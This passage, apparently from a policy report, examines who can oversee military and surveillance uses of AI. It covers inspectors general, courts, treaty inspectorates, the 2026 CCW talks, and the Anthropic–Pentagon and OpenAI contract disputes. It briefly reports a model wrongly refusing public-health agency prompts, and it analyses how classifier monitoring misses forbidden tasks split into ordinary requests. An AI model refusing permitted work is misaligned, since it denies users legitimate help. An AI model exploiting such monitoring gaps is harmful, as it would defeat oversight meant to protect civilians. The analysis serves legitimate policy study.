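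An inspector general can only recommend changes, and the defence secretary may block a Pentagon investigation that touches on operational plans or intelligence, as long as Congress is told. Investigating an AI-assisted strike would involve both plans and intelligence. The job has also become less secure. In January 2025 President Donald Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general in one night, including the Pentagon's. A federal judge ruled the dismissals unlawful that September but did not reinstate anyone.

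The Pentagon's operational test office has the most relevant skills. Congress created it in 1983 because the armed services had been testing their own weapons and, critics said, doing so too leniently. Its director reports to Congress as well as to the defence secretary, and the law generally prevents a major weapon from entering full production until the director has reported on realistic tests. In 1985 such tests showed that the Sergeant York, an anti-aircraft gun guided by radar and a computer, could not do its job, and the defence secretary cancelled it after the army had spent about $1.8 billion.

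This weapon failed a test and then disappeared, which is rare. But the rule on full production suits ships and aircraft better than cheap drones, or software that changes every few weeks. The office also depends on the department it tests. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut its staff from 94 to 46. The Arms Control Association reports a proposal to cut the office's budget by two-thirds for 2027, while the Senate Armed Services Committee wants to give it more work. Congress could reject the cut. Without the staff to run demanding tests, the office would keep its legal powers but have less evidence on which to use them.

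### Committees, courts and commissioners

Legislative committees can cut a programme's funding, which no inspector general can do. In 2003 Congress ended funding for Total Information Awareness, a Pentagon research programme that aimed to find terrorists by searching for patterns in purchases, travel and other personal records. AI now makes this kind of analysis easier. Congress shut the programme's office but let some of the tools continue for foreign intelligence, and journalists later found that parts of the research had moved to the National Security Agency (NSA).

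Committees can also write conditions into law. The Senate committee's draft defence bill would forbid using AI or autonomous systems for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The committee left out Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's wider proposal to ban AI from nuclear targeting as well. According to the Arms Control Association, the draft is also less specific about domestic surveillance than bills by other Democratic senators. The Republican majority accepted most of a Democratic text, which suggests that committees can agree across parties on weapons, even if the result is weaker than some members wanted.

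Members of the intelligence committees see many secrets but often cannot use what they learn. In March 2013 Senator Ron Wyden publicly asked the director of national intelligence, James Clapper, whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans. Clapper said it did not do so wittingly. Wyden knew about the NSA's phone records programme, but secrecy rules kept him from contradicting Clapper in public. Voters learned about the programme from Edward Snowden three months later.

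Committees are short of technical staff too, and Congress abolished its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995. Their independence varies with elections, because members may not want to embarrass a president of their own party. A government can also ignore a committee that doesn't control the budget. British ministers, for example, declined a House of Lords committee's 2023 recommendation to adopt a definition of autonomous weapons.

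The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which approves the rules for Section 702, has more direct power. The chief justice chooses its 11 members from sitting federal judges, whom a president cannot dismiss. They meet in secret and usually hear only the government's side, but since 2015 they have been able to appoint outside lawyers and technical experts to advise them.

Government lawyers often change or withdraw an application once the court objects. In 2013 the court's presiding judge counted such cases for three months and found that 24% of applications had changed substantially. Critics call the court a rubber stamp because it rejected only about a dozen of nearly 34,000 applications between 1979 and 2012, but that figure is misleading because it leaves out these changes and withdrawals.

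The court has also forced larger changes. In 2011 it ruled that part of the NSA's collection from internet cables was unconstitutional, because the agency was collecting tens of thousands of messages a year between people inside the United States. The agency tightened its procedures and deleted older data. But the same court had been approving the bulk collection of Americans' phone records since 2006, on a reading of the law that few outsiders accepted once they saw it. Independent judges can make serious mistakes when nobody argues against the government. This court also has no authority over weapons, so Amodei's proposal for a court with an "off switch" would need a new law and probably a new court.

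The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board was supposed to supply some of the missing argument. Congress set it up after the attacks of 11 September 2001 to examine counterterrorism programmes. It has five seats, of which one party can hold at most three, and its members can read classified files. It cannot stop a programme, but its reports have been influential. In 2014 it examined the phone records programme and found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the records had changed the outcome of an investigation. Congress restricted the programme the next year, though Snowden's leaks and a court ruling had also put pressure on legislators.

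In January 2025 Trump removed the board's three Democratic members, including the computer scientist Edward Felten, which left one member. The board kept its legal right to see secret files, but it needed three members to open new investigations or issue reports as a board. Two of the removed members sued, and a district judge ruled in their favour that May, but an appeals court put the ruling on hold.

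Britain protects its equivalent better. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner is a senior judge who leads other judges, called judicial commissioners, and a staff of inspectors. The prime minister appoints the commissioner on the recommendation of the country's top judges and the lord chancellor, and in most circumstances can dismiss the commissioner only if both houses of Parliament agree. The agencies must give inspectors the documents and help they ask for, and a panel of scientists advises on technology.

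A minister and a commissioner must both approve the most intrusive warrants, an arrangement called the "double lock". Commissioners refuse very few. Supporters say that officials prepare careful applications because they know a judge will read them. Critics reply that commissioners review the minister's reasoning rather than deciding afresh whether the surveillance is justified. The inspections have had clearer effects. After the commissioner found in 2019 that the security service MI5 had handled intercepted data unlawfully, inspectors kept returning while the agency repaired its systems.

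The Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about secret surveillance, can cancel warrants, order agencies to destroy records and award compensation. It opened in 2000 and first ruled against an intelligence agency in 2015. It held that GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, had broken human rights law by receiving data from the NSA's surveillance programmes, because the public had not known what rules applied. But the government had disclosed some of those rules during the case, and the tribunal decided that this made the practice lawful from then on. The case therefore gave the public more information about the rules but hardly changed what GCHQ did.

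Both British bodies deal with covert powers. The double lock does not cover a marked van that scans faces on a shopping street or a targeting system that the army uses abroad.

### Inspectorates for nuclear and chemical weapons

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) tells countries whether others are keeping their promises about nuclear material, which no national overseer can do. It began work in 1957, and its inspectors now check materials in most of the world's countries, using seals, cameras, samples and the operators' own accounts. The inspectors can count this material. The agency treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a first bomb, so a state has to explain where each kilogram has gone.

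In 1992 the IAEA analyzed samples from North Korea and found that the country had not declared all its plutonium. North Korea refused inspectors access to two suspect sites, and the agency referred the matter to the UN Security Council. North Korea tested a bomb in 2006. The inspectors had detected the breach, but stopping it was up to governments. The IAEA has been more successful with states that wanted to cooperate, such as South Africa, where it confirmed in the 1990s that the government had dismantled its six bombs.

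The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) is a better model in one important respect, because the treaty it enforces applies the same ban to all 193 members. The main nuclear treaty lets five powers keep their bombs and does not require them to accept the same inspections as other members. A similar arrangement for autonomous weapons would exempt the armies most likely to use them. Since the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997, OPCW inspectors have watched members destroy every declared stockpile, about 72,000 tonnes in all. The United States destroyed the last of its share in July 2023.

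A member of the OPCW can also demand a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site in another member's territory, and the other member has no right to refuse. No member has ever used this power. Governments may fear retaliation, or worry that finding nothing would clear a guilty state. The organisation also could not prevent chemical attacks in Syria after the country joined in 2013.

No such agency exists for autonomous weapons. Governments discuss them in the CCW's group of governmental experts, which has no inspectors and no right to see a weapon or its records. Its members are the governments that an overseer would need to watch, and any of them can block a decision. The group has technical skill because some delegations bring engineers and military lawyers. It has produced the agreed elements and made governments explain their positions, but it has not stopped or changed any weapon.

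The group is more like the diplomats who wrote the chemical weapons treaty than an inspectorate, so it would be unfair to fault it for not doing an inspectorate's job. Those diplomats also worked by consensus in Geneva, from 1980 to 1992, and still agreed on inspectors with strong powers, so the consensus rule doesn't make a serious treaty impossible. But the Americans and the Soviets had by then decided that they could do without chemical weapons, and the leading military powers have made no such decision about autonomous weapons.

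Some people have proposed a treaty implementation organisation, an international body that would check compliance with a treaty on autonomous weapons. Governments would first have to agree on the treaty, and inspectors would then have trouble finding something to count. The Zaporizhzhia drone ran on a cheap commercial module, and a warehouse full of these modules would not prove that anyone was building autonomous weapons.

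### The November 2026 review conference

The CCW's parties had a chance to begin negotiations when they met in Geneva in November 2026. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on LAWS in March 2026*, the expert group's previous mandate gave it ten days that year to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" without specifying what kind of instrument. Supporters of a treaty wanted the next mandate to start negotiations on a binding protocol.

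They disagreed about the timetable. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of negotiation and a draft protocol within a year. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, suggested 15 days in 2027 and another 15 in 2028, according to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted negotiations to begin by the end of 2026.

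On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a UN General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, up from 156 the year before. But countries can vote for such a resolution without supporting a treaty. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots complained that the 2025 resolution only encouraged states to hold further exchanges and did not reflect the majority's wish for urgent negotiations. A better measure of support for a treaty is the group's count, in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, of 98 states that support a binding instrument or are open to one.

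On the other side, the United States preferred voluntary norms, as Jurist reports. The Jerusalem Post's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* also names Israel as an opponent. Russia, which considers existing law sufficient, delayed the conference on its first day by blocking the agenda.

The most detailed account of what followed comes from Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. He writes for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, and the decisive meetings took place behind closed doors, so some of his account rests on what delegates told him. By Thursday evening, delegates had put the main parts of Schialer's proposal in square brackets, which mark disputed text. One suggestion was to replace "negotiate" with "consider and formulate", the verbs of the old mandate, which would have left the group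 doing much the same work as before. The wording then grew weaker through Friday and into Saturday morning:

| Time | What the experts would do |
|---|---|
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", a term nobody could explain |
| Friday night | Negotiate a protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding parts |
| About 2:00 on Saturday | Negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
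| By 3:30 on Saturday | "Elaborate" an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

The head of the Russian delegation reportedly said that Moscow had not authorized the delegation to agree to any negotiations. If so, the majority's concessions on the treaty's content could not have won Russia over.

Supporters and critics of the outcome both have a case. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador presided, called it a "significant step forward" in a statement that Ziegler reproduces. The experts may now draft an instrument, which goes further than their earlier work on a list of elements. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that people could view it pessimistically, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Beatrice Fihn, the founder of Lex International,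 said the decision merely postponed the problem by two years.

The mandate leaves open whether the instrument will be binding, prohibit any weapons, or create a body to check compliance. The experts must agree on the text by consensus, and the parties must then adopt it by consensus, so Russia or the United States could block it at either stage. A government that opposes binding rules can take part for two years without making any concessions.

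Løvold concludes that states that want a treaty should pursue it elsewhere. When the CCW failed to ban anti-personnel landmines in the 1990s, a group of states wrote a ban outside it. In 2013, after Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on a treaty regulating the arms trade, supporters took the text to the General Assembly, which adopted it by vote within a week. But neither the United States nor Russia has joined the landmine ban, and an inspectorate for autonomous weapons would have no right to enter a country that had not joined the treaty. The majority can have a strong treaty fairly soon or wait for one that includes the military powers, and the November conference gave little reason to expect a strong treaty that includes them by 2028.

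### Can two overseers make up for each other's weaknesses?

The users of a military or surveillance programme tend to control the bodies that know the most about it. The ratings below are rough judgments based on each body's powers and record.

| Body | Independence | Access to secrets | Technical skill | Power to stop the use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon senior review | Low | High | High | Yes, before fielding |
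| Article 36 legal review | Low | High | Varies | Varies by country |
| Inspectors general | Medium | High, unless blocked | Medium | No |
| Operational test office | Medium | High | High | Can delay large programmes |
| Congressional committees | Varies with elections | Medium | Low | Yes, through laws and budgets |
| Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court | High | Medium | Medium | Yes, for surveillance |
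| US privacy board | Low since 2025 | High | Low since 2025 | No |
| UK commissioner | High | High | Medium | Yes, for covert surveillance |
| UK tribunal | High | High | Medium | Yes, after a complaint |
| CCW expert group | None | None | Varies | No |

Governments give access to people they trust, which means people they have chosen. An outsider also has to know what to ask for, whereas a test engineer may notice a problem on a screen by accident. The surveillance court's judges can demand any document relevant to an application, but they rarely learn about problems that the agencies haven't noticed or have decided not to mention.

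An overseer can have both independence and good access. The British commissioner has both because Parliament required the agencies to cooperate and made the commissioner hard to dismiss. A legislature could give an overseer of military AI the same protections. Generals would object that outsiders might leak plans or slow operations down. That is a serious worry if outsiders must approve strikes during a battle, but a much weaker objection to their inspecting records afterwards, since judges and inspectors have handled intelligence secrets for decades.

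Where no single body passes all four tests, an insider with access can work with an outsider who has power. This has worked at least once. In 2016 the NSA's inspector general and compliance staff found that analysts had been making forbidden searches for Americans in data from internet cables. The government reported the searches to the surveillance court, which could not have found them itself. The court then delayed its yearly approval of the programme, which the inspector general had no power to do. In 2017 the agency stopped collecting messages that merely mentioned a target, a practice that privacy groups had opposed for years.

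The arrangement worked because the agency's permission expired each year unless a judge renewed it. This gave officials a reason to report problems before the judge heard about them from someone else. An inspector who reports to a committee that faces no deadline has much less influence.

Pairing an insider with an outsider stops a breach only if both do their part. Suppose the insider reports 80% of serious breaches and the outsider acts on 70% of the reports. Together they stop only 56% of the breaches (0.8 × 0.7). A second route to the outsider would help. If whistleblowers independently reported half of the breaches that the insider missed, 90% would reach the outsider and the pair would stop 63%. Stopping many more would require the outsider to act on a larger share of the reports.

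Both bodies also need protection from the president. Within a few days in January 2025, Trump dismissed the inspectors general and most of the privacy board. The two bodies had different jobs, but the president could disable both, so having two added little security against him. A judge whom the president cannot remove is a better partner for an inspector than a second official he can dismiss.

Judges already oversee surveillance in both Britain and the United States. Pentagon insiders, including its testers, lawyers and inspector general, could find a problem with a weapon, but no court or commissioner can ground a drone because of what they find. These insiders send their reports to the officials who wanted the weapon and to congressional committees, which usually act through an annual bill.

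## AI companies as overseers of their government customers

An AI company knows its model better than any judge or inspector general does and can refuse to supply it. If the company runs the model on its own servers, it may also be able to see a customer's requests and block some of them. Suppliers might therefore hold armies and intelligence agencies to conditions that no legislature has imposed. Two American companies tried this in different ways in 2026. Anthropic insisted on two firm prohibitions but could not see whether the Pentagon followed them. OpenAI accepted looser wording and relied on its ability to monitor and block requests.

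### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. US agencies had been using Claude since 2024, under a policy that allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon did not treat these limits as a security risk at the time, and it had cleared Anthropic for top-secret work after 18 months of vetting. This history, most of it undisputed, comes from Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

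That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for its own staff. Officials told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made this demand general policy in a memo that required "any lawful use" language in every Pentagon contract for AI services. Officials had 180 days to comply (Tillipman 2026, *Military AI Policy by Contract*). In the memo, Hegseth also told them to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications".

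Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two prohibitions. Amodei gave the Pentagon technical reasons as well as moral ones. He wrote that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended and was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. He also offered to help the department move to another supplier.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. Otherwise he would label the company a supply chain risk, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without restrictions. The two threats are hard to believe together, because invoking the Act implied that the government could not do without a model that the label implied was too dangerous to use.

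Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The formal designation followed on 3 March. Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating the contract, gave the rationale for it in a four-page memo. On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

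### The Pentagon's case

Michael had explained the department's position in February, in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon CTO urges Anthropic to ‘cross the Rubicon’ on military AI*. Congress passes surveillance laws, the president signs them and agencies write the detailed rules. If a company adds its own limits, he argued, it makes policy that nobody elected it to make. This is a good argument whatever the limits are. If another supplier forbade the military to use its model to defend a particular ally, many people who praised Anthropic would be appalled.

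However, a company does not make law by declining to sell something for one purpose, because the government can buy from someone else. Hegseth told Amodei that he had many other vendors. Elected legislators have also decided less than Michael implied. The main American rules on autonomous weapons are in a directive that the Pentagon wrote and can rewrite, and government lawyers decided that agencies could buy location data without a warrant. "Any lawful use" therefore leaves many of these questions to the executive branch.

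Michael's other argument concerned troops in danger. He asked what the military should do if it had 90 seconds to shoot down a hypersonic missile and people could not react fast enough. He said Anthropic's leaders had suggested in December 2025 that officials could call the company in real time to ask for an exception to one of its limits. No commander could make that call in 90 seconds. A model can also refuse a legitimate request without anyone at the company intending it. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, and Anthropic had to work with its partners to fix this.

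The danger to troops depends on whether a supplier can interfere. Anthropic gave evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it could not access, alter or shut down a model once it was on military systems. The government then stopped relying on the possibility of a remote shutdown and argued instead that Anthropic might hide unwanted behaviour in a future version. But the Pentagon and its cloud providers test every new version before anyone uses it in operations.

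Government lawyers answered that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon cannot evaluate them as it would hardware, according to ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). That is a serious problem, but it applies to every company's model, and the government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box". A supplier that signs an "any lawful use" clause could still deliver a model that fails in combat.

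### Two courts and two supply chain laws

The Pentagon had designated Anthropic under two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge the designations in different courts. On 27 August 2026 Judge Lin ruled on the designation under the older law, Section 3252, and on the wider bans. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a chance to respond beforehand. Section 3252 concerns the risk that an adversary may sabotage or subvert a system, and she held that an open disagreement about contract terms was not such a risk. She also noted that the department's rules require the under secretary for intelligence, not the official negotiating the contract, to provide a risk assessment.

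Under Lin's ruling, the government may not punish a supplier for criticising it, but it can still respond to the supplier's conditions by taking its business elsewhere. Lin stressed that the Pentagon could choose whichever vendor it liked. As Guariglia (2026) points out in *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic*, she did not decide whether a company's choices about how customers may use its technology are themselves protected speech.

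The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, considered the other designation, which rests on a 2018 law. In April it refused to suspend the exclusion while the case continued. It weighed the financial risk to one company against having judges manage military purchases "during an active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September it ruled for the Pentagon, two to one.

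Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarises the court's reasoning. The 2018 law covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product so as to "deny" its function, and the majority held that the person need not have a bad motive. The judges accepted that Anthropic might have noble intentions. But the company shapes each new version of Claude through training, and they thought the Pentagon could not be expected to keep using old ones. They also found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on AI safety.

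This interpretation could cover almost any safeguard that blocks a lawful request, since blocking a request denies a function. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented, would have limited "manipulate" to deceptive and subversive acts. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to "[a]gree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

Neither case is over. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its challenge, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports. Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) predicted on 20 November that the court would probably grant the rehearing, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive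 in three major cases since 2018. Lin's ruling was still in effect when the appeals court decided, though the government was expected to fight it, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Meanwhile, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems under the 2018 law.

The dispute also shows how much pressure a customer can put on a supplier that tries to oversee it. Anthropic told Lin that the full set of penalties could cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue, far more than its Pentagon agreement was worth. Other companies can estimate what a similar refusal might cost them.

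### OpenAI's terms, clause by clause

OpenAI announced its own Pentagon agreement within hours of Hegseth's announcement. OpenAI describes three red lines: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores. The contract clauses it published are narrower than those descriptions.

They first permit the Pentagon to use the system for "all lawful purposes", consistent with the law, its operational requirements and established safety protocols, and then set limits.

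The weapons clause prohibits using the system to "independently direct autonomous weapons", but only "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The prohibition therefore depends on some other rule requiring human control. The obvious candidate is Directive 3000.09, but it mainly requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", not human control. OpenAI could argue that the two mean the same thing, but a Pentagon lawyer could answer that no existing policy triggers the clause. The word "independently" narrows the prohibition further, since a model that proposes targets to a hurried officer isn't directing weapons independently.

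The clause on other high-stakes decisions likewise stops the system from taking over a decision only if existing rules already require a human to approve it. Another sentence requires rigorous testing of AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, as the directive already does.

On surveillance, the original text required the Pentagon to follow the Constitution and several intelligence laws, and forbade "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. Very little government surveillance is unconstrained. The NSA had rules about which numbers analysts could look up even when it collected nearly everyone's phone records. The text also barred domestic law enforcement, except where the law permits it. It named the Posse Comitatus Act, which generally keeps the army out of police work but has exceptions.

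After a public backlash, OpenAI and the Pentagon added stronger language on 2 March. The new terms forbid the Pentagon from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, including deliberate tracking with data bought from brokers. Unlike a plain "any lawful use" contract, they appear to forbid an agency from searching purchased location data to deliberately track an American. The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement.

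The word "intentionally" leaves a gap. Suppose an analyst gives the model purchased phone data and asks it to identify everyone who has been in contact with a foreign charity, and the answer includes 300 Americans. The analyst can say that the charity was the target and the Americans turned up by accident. Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, warns that the qualifier "may swallow the prohibition" unless the contract defines domestic surveillance to include such foreseeable results. The qualifier also makes a breach harder to prove, because a log can show which names the model produced but not the analyst's intent.

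### What OpenAI could detect

OpenAI relies on its safety stack (trained refusals, filters and monitoring) to catch what the contract might miss. It says it retains full discretion over this stack, although none of the published clauses mentions this discretion. The company also runs the model only in the cloud and has staff with security clearances working with the government. Each measure would give the company different evidence.

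| Measure | What OpenAI could learn | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud-only hosting | Which requests reach the model, if staff can read the logs | What people do with the answers |
| Classifiers | Which requests resemble a forbidden use | A forbidden task split into ordinary requests |
| Cleared staff | The purpose and setting of projects they work on | Projects that officials don't show them |

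A classifier is a program that sorts requests into categories, such as acceptable and suspicious. It can block an obviously suspicious request, such as one to list the protesters in a file of Americans' phone records. But a request to list the phones that were near an address on Saturday could come from an officer tracking protesters or from one investigating a threat to a base. The classifier works from the request's wording and the data, which might not reveal the officer's purpose or the phone owners' nationality.

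Breaches are also likely to be rare among ordinary requests, so most alerts could be false, as when software scans a crowd for a few wanted faces. Suppose the military sends a million requests a day and 20 of them break the terms. A classifier that catches 90% of breaches and wrongly flags 0.1% of other requests would produce 18 correct alerts and about 1,000 false ones. Ten reviewers working eight hours each would have less than five minutes per alert. They might need much longer, since they would often have to ask an officer what a request was for.

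It is uncertain whether the cleared staff could get answers. OpenAI describes them as "in the loop", but they do not approve each request the way an officer in the loop approves each attack. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, told employees, "You do not get to make operational decisions," according to Tillipman. The staff also depend on the government for their clearances. If they found a breach, secrecy laws would keep them from telling the public, but they could raise it with cleared colleagues, an inspector general or the congressional intelligence committees.

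Even so, OpenAI would see more than Anthropic did. The government version of Claude had a monitor that recorded a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic could not see the scores and the monitor could not block anything. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic's limits on military use were purely contractual, and it could not enforce them technically. OpenAI's complaint that other companies rely mainly on usage policies is therefore fair in Anthropic's case. Anthropic's prohibitions were clearer than OpenAI's, but the company would probably have learned of a violation only from a whistleblower or a journalist.

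### Does cloud hosting rule out autonomous weapons?

OpenAI says its contract cannot lead to fully autonomous weapons because such weapons would need edge deployment, in which the model runs on the weapon itself. Some weapons do need it. The drone that exploded in Zaporizhzhia had no antenna, so it could not have used a model in a data centre. Armies facing heavy jamming will want more weapons like it, but OpenAI's largest models would not fit on a cheap onboard computer. Cloud hosting is also too slow for some defences. A missile travelling at 300 metres a second covers 1.5 kilometres during a five-second wait for an answer.

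But whether a weapon is autonomous doesn't depend on where its computer is. A loitering munition with a satellite link could circle for 20 minutes and send a photograph to a data centre every ten seconds. A program there could run each photograph through a model and order an attack if the model identifies a rocket launcher. Nobody would approve the target, and only the camera and steering would run on the munition itself. A five-second delay would hardly matter for a parked launcher.

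A model in the cloud could also do its work before launch. It might choose 50 targets from the night's satellite images, and other software could load the coordinates into drones that fly without a link. If no person reviewed the list, a machine would have selected the targets, just as if the model had been on board. Engineers could also use the model to label thousands of training images for a much smaller recognition program and install only that program on the drone, in which case OpenAI's model would have helped to create the weapon without ever directing it.

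Cloud hosting therefore makes some autonomous weapons impractical and others easier to detect. The munition that sends a photograph every ten seconds would leave a distinctive pattern of requests that a classifier could look for. An engineer's request to label pictures of vehicles would be much harder to distinguish from ordinary image analysis.

### Tillipman's objections and OpenAI's answers

Tillipman is concerned less with any one clause than with who interprets the terms. Anthropic wanted explicit prohibitions that it could enforce itself. OpenAI's terms refer to laws and Pentagon policies, and the government usually decides what those mean when it acts. OpenAI could object, but a formal dispute might not end until months or years later.

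OpenAI says the contract refers to surveillance and weapons rules as they stand today, so a later government could not loosen the terms by changing the rules. But the published text gives a version date only for Directive 3000.09. Freezing the rules would also not prevent new interpretations of them, such as the one the NSA's phone records programme rested on. Tillipman argues that outsiders cannot tell how the freeze works without seeing the full agreement.

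She also doubts that a supplier could enforce the terms in time. Under ordinary federal contracts, a company in a dispute usually has to keep working and seek compensation later. The Pentagon often buys AI through more flexible "other transaction" agreements, which fall outside the usual disputes law and contain only the remedies the parties negotiate. OpenAI has not said which kind it signed. It says it could terminate the contract after a violation, but that would be too late to prevent the violation.

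The safety stack is OpenAI's best reply, because it could prevent a forbidden use rather than leave the parties to argue about it afterwards. Tillipman agrees that it may be the most meaningful protection on offer, but asks what happens if it blocks something the "all lawful purposes" clause permits. Hegseth's memo suggests that the Pentagon would want the block removed. The General Services Administration, which buys for civilian agencies, has drafted a clause that would similarly stop AI systems from refusing tasks because of a supplier's own policies.

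Altman hopes that OpenAI's models will be good enough for the government to work with the company "even if our safety stack annoys them". He also expects at least one competitor, probably xAI, to offer to do whatever the government wants. If he is right, OpenAI's power as an overseer depends on its lead over competitors and could shrink when one of them releases a better model. A law imposing the same limits on every supplier would remove that problem and answer Michael's complaint that companies are making policy. Tillipman also thinks decisions about such limits belong to Congress and the courts.

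### Google and Microsoft

Google accepted weaker terms than OpenAI's in 2026, when it agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks. According to ClearanceJobs, which drew on a report by The Information, the main limit is an agreement that Gemini is not meant for mass surveillance inside the United States or for autonomous weapons, and "should not be used for" either "without appropriate human oversight and control". Contracts normally use "shall not" or "will not" for firm duties, so "should not" sounds more like advice. The oversight condition also seems to apply to both uses, in which case mass surveillance of Americans would be acceptable with enough oversight.

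Google's clause mentions target selection, which OpenAI's published terms do not. But the word "appropriate" has the same weakness as in the Pentagon's directive, because an officer's quick approval might satisfy it. The agreement also requires Google to adjust its safety settings and filters. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told ClearanceJobs that Google cannot veto uses or see how the military deploys the model, and dismissed the limits as "public relations language". Krell is an outside commentator, so his description needs some caution. A Google spokesperson called the arrangement a responsible way to support national security.

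Google also refused to continue with Project Maven, a Pentagon programme for analysing drone footage, after its employees protested in 2018. The programme continued with other companies, and Maven is now used to propose targets for American strikes. Google's withdrawal kept its staff out of the work but imposed no conditions on the Pentagon.

Microsoft is a rare example of a supplier that acted against a military customer. In August 2025 The Guardian, +972 Magazine and the Israeli site Local Call reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, was storing recordings of vast numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft, whose terms prohibit mass surveillance of civilians, opened a review. In September it announced that it had found evidence supporting parts of the report and had disabled some storage and AI services for a unit of the Israeli defence ministry.

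Three months before the article appeared, Microsoft had said that an earlier review found no evidence that the ministry was breaking its terms. The recordings were in Microsoft's own data centres, but it had promised customers not to read their content. Even its second review examined business records and not the stored files. Journalists found out from people with inside knowledge. A cloud provider therefore can't tell what a customer does with data just by hosting it. OpenAI's classifiers could detect more because they examine the requests themselves, but they need the kind of access that Microsoft had given up.

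Withdrawing the services may not have ended the surveillance. The Guardian reported that the unit moved the data off Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands within days of the original article and planned to use Amazon's cloud. Microsoft was in a stronger position than Anthropic because Israel could not threaten Microsoft's business in the United States.

### Models inside another company's platform

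An AI company sees least of how the military uses its model when it doesn't deal with the military directly. Anthropic provided Claude through partners such as Palantir, an integrator (a company that combines models, data and other software into one product). Soldiers use the integrator's product and may not know which model it uses.

Suppose a targeting platform receives satellite images, intercepted calls and a list of buildings. It might use one model to translate the calls, another to count the vehicles in the images and a third to summarise the results, then rank the buildings for attack with its own software. The company that made the translation model would have contributed to every strike, but even if it could read every request, it would see only conversations and their translations. It wouldn't know whether the platform ranked the buildings or whether an officer checked the ranking.

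The integrator could see much more of this, but it has its own contract with the Pentagon to protect. Tillipman explains that the model's developer may have rights only against the integrator, under a separate commercial agreement, while the integrator deals with the government. The developer's conditions then have to be carried through two contracts, and outsiders usually cannot read either of them. Keeping the model in the developer's cloud does not help if the integrator sends the requests and removes the names and purposes first.

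A developer can always ask how its technology was used. According to press reports that Anthropic gave the court, the company raised concerns with Palantir about its own technology's role in the January 2026 operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei later told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use. But Michael already doubted whether the company would let its software keep working in an operation it disliked, and he cited the episode in his memo as evidence of hostility. Emelia Probasco, a researcher at Georgetown University, told DefenseScoop that she saw no reason to be upset about a supplier asking how the military used a new and unpredictable technology.

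A contract could protect such questions by requiring the integrator to keep records of how it uses each model, letting a few cleared employees of the developer inspect those records after an operation, and forbidding the government to penalise the developer for asking. The developer would have no veto during a battle, so this would avoid the delay that worries the Pentagon. The Pentagon would still have to agree to such a contract, and the 2018 law, as the D.C. Circuit now reads it, gives companies a strong reason not to press for one.

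## Checking whether a weapon was under human control

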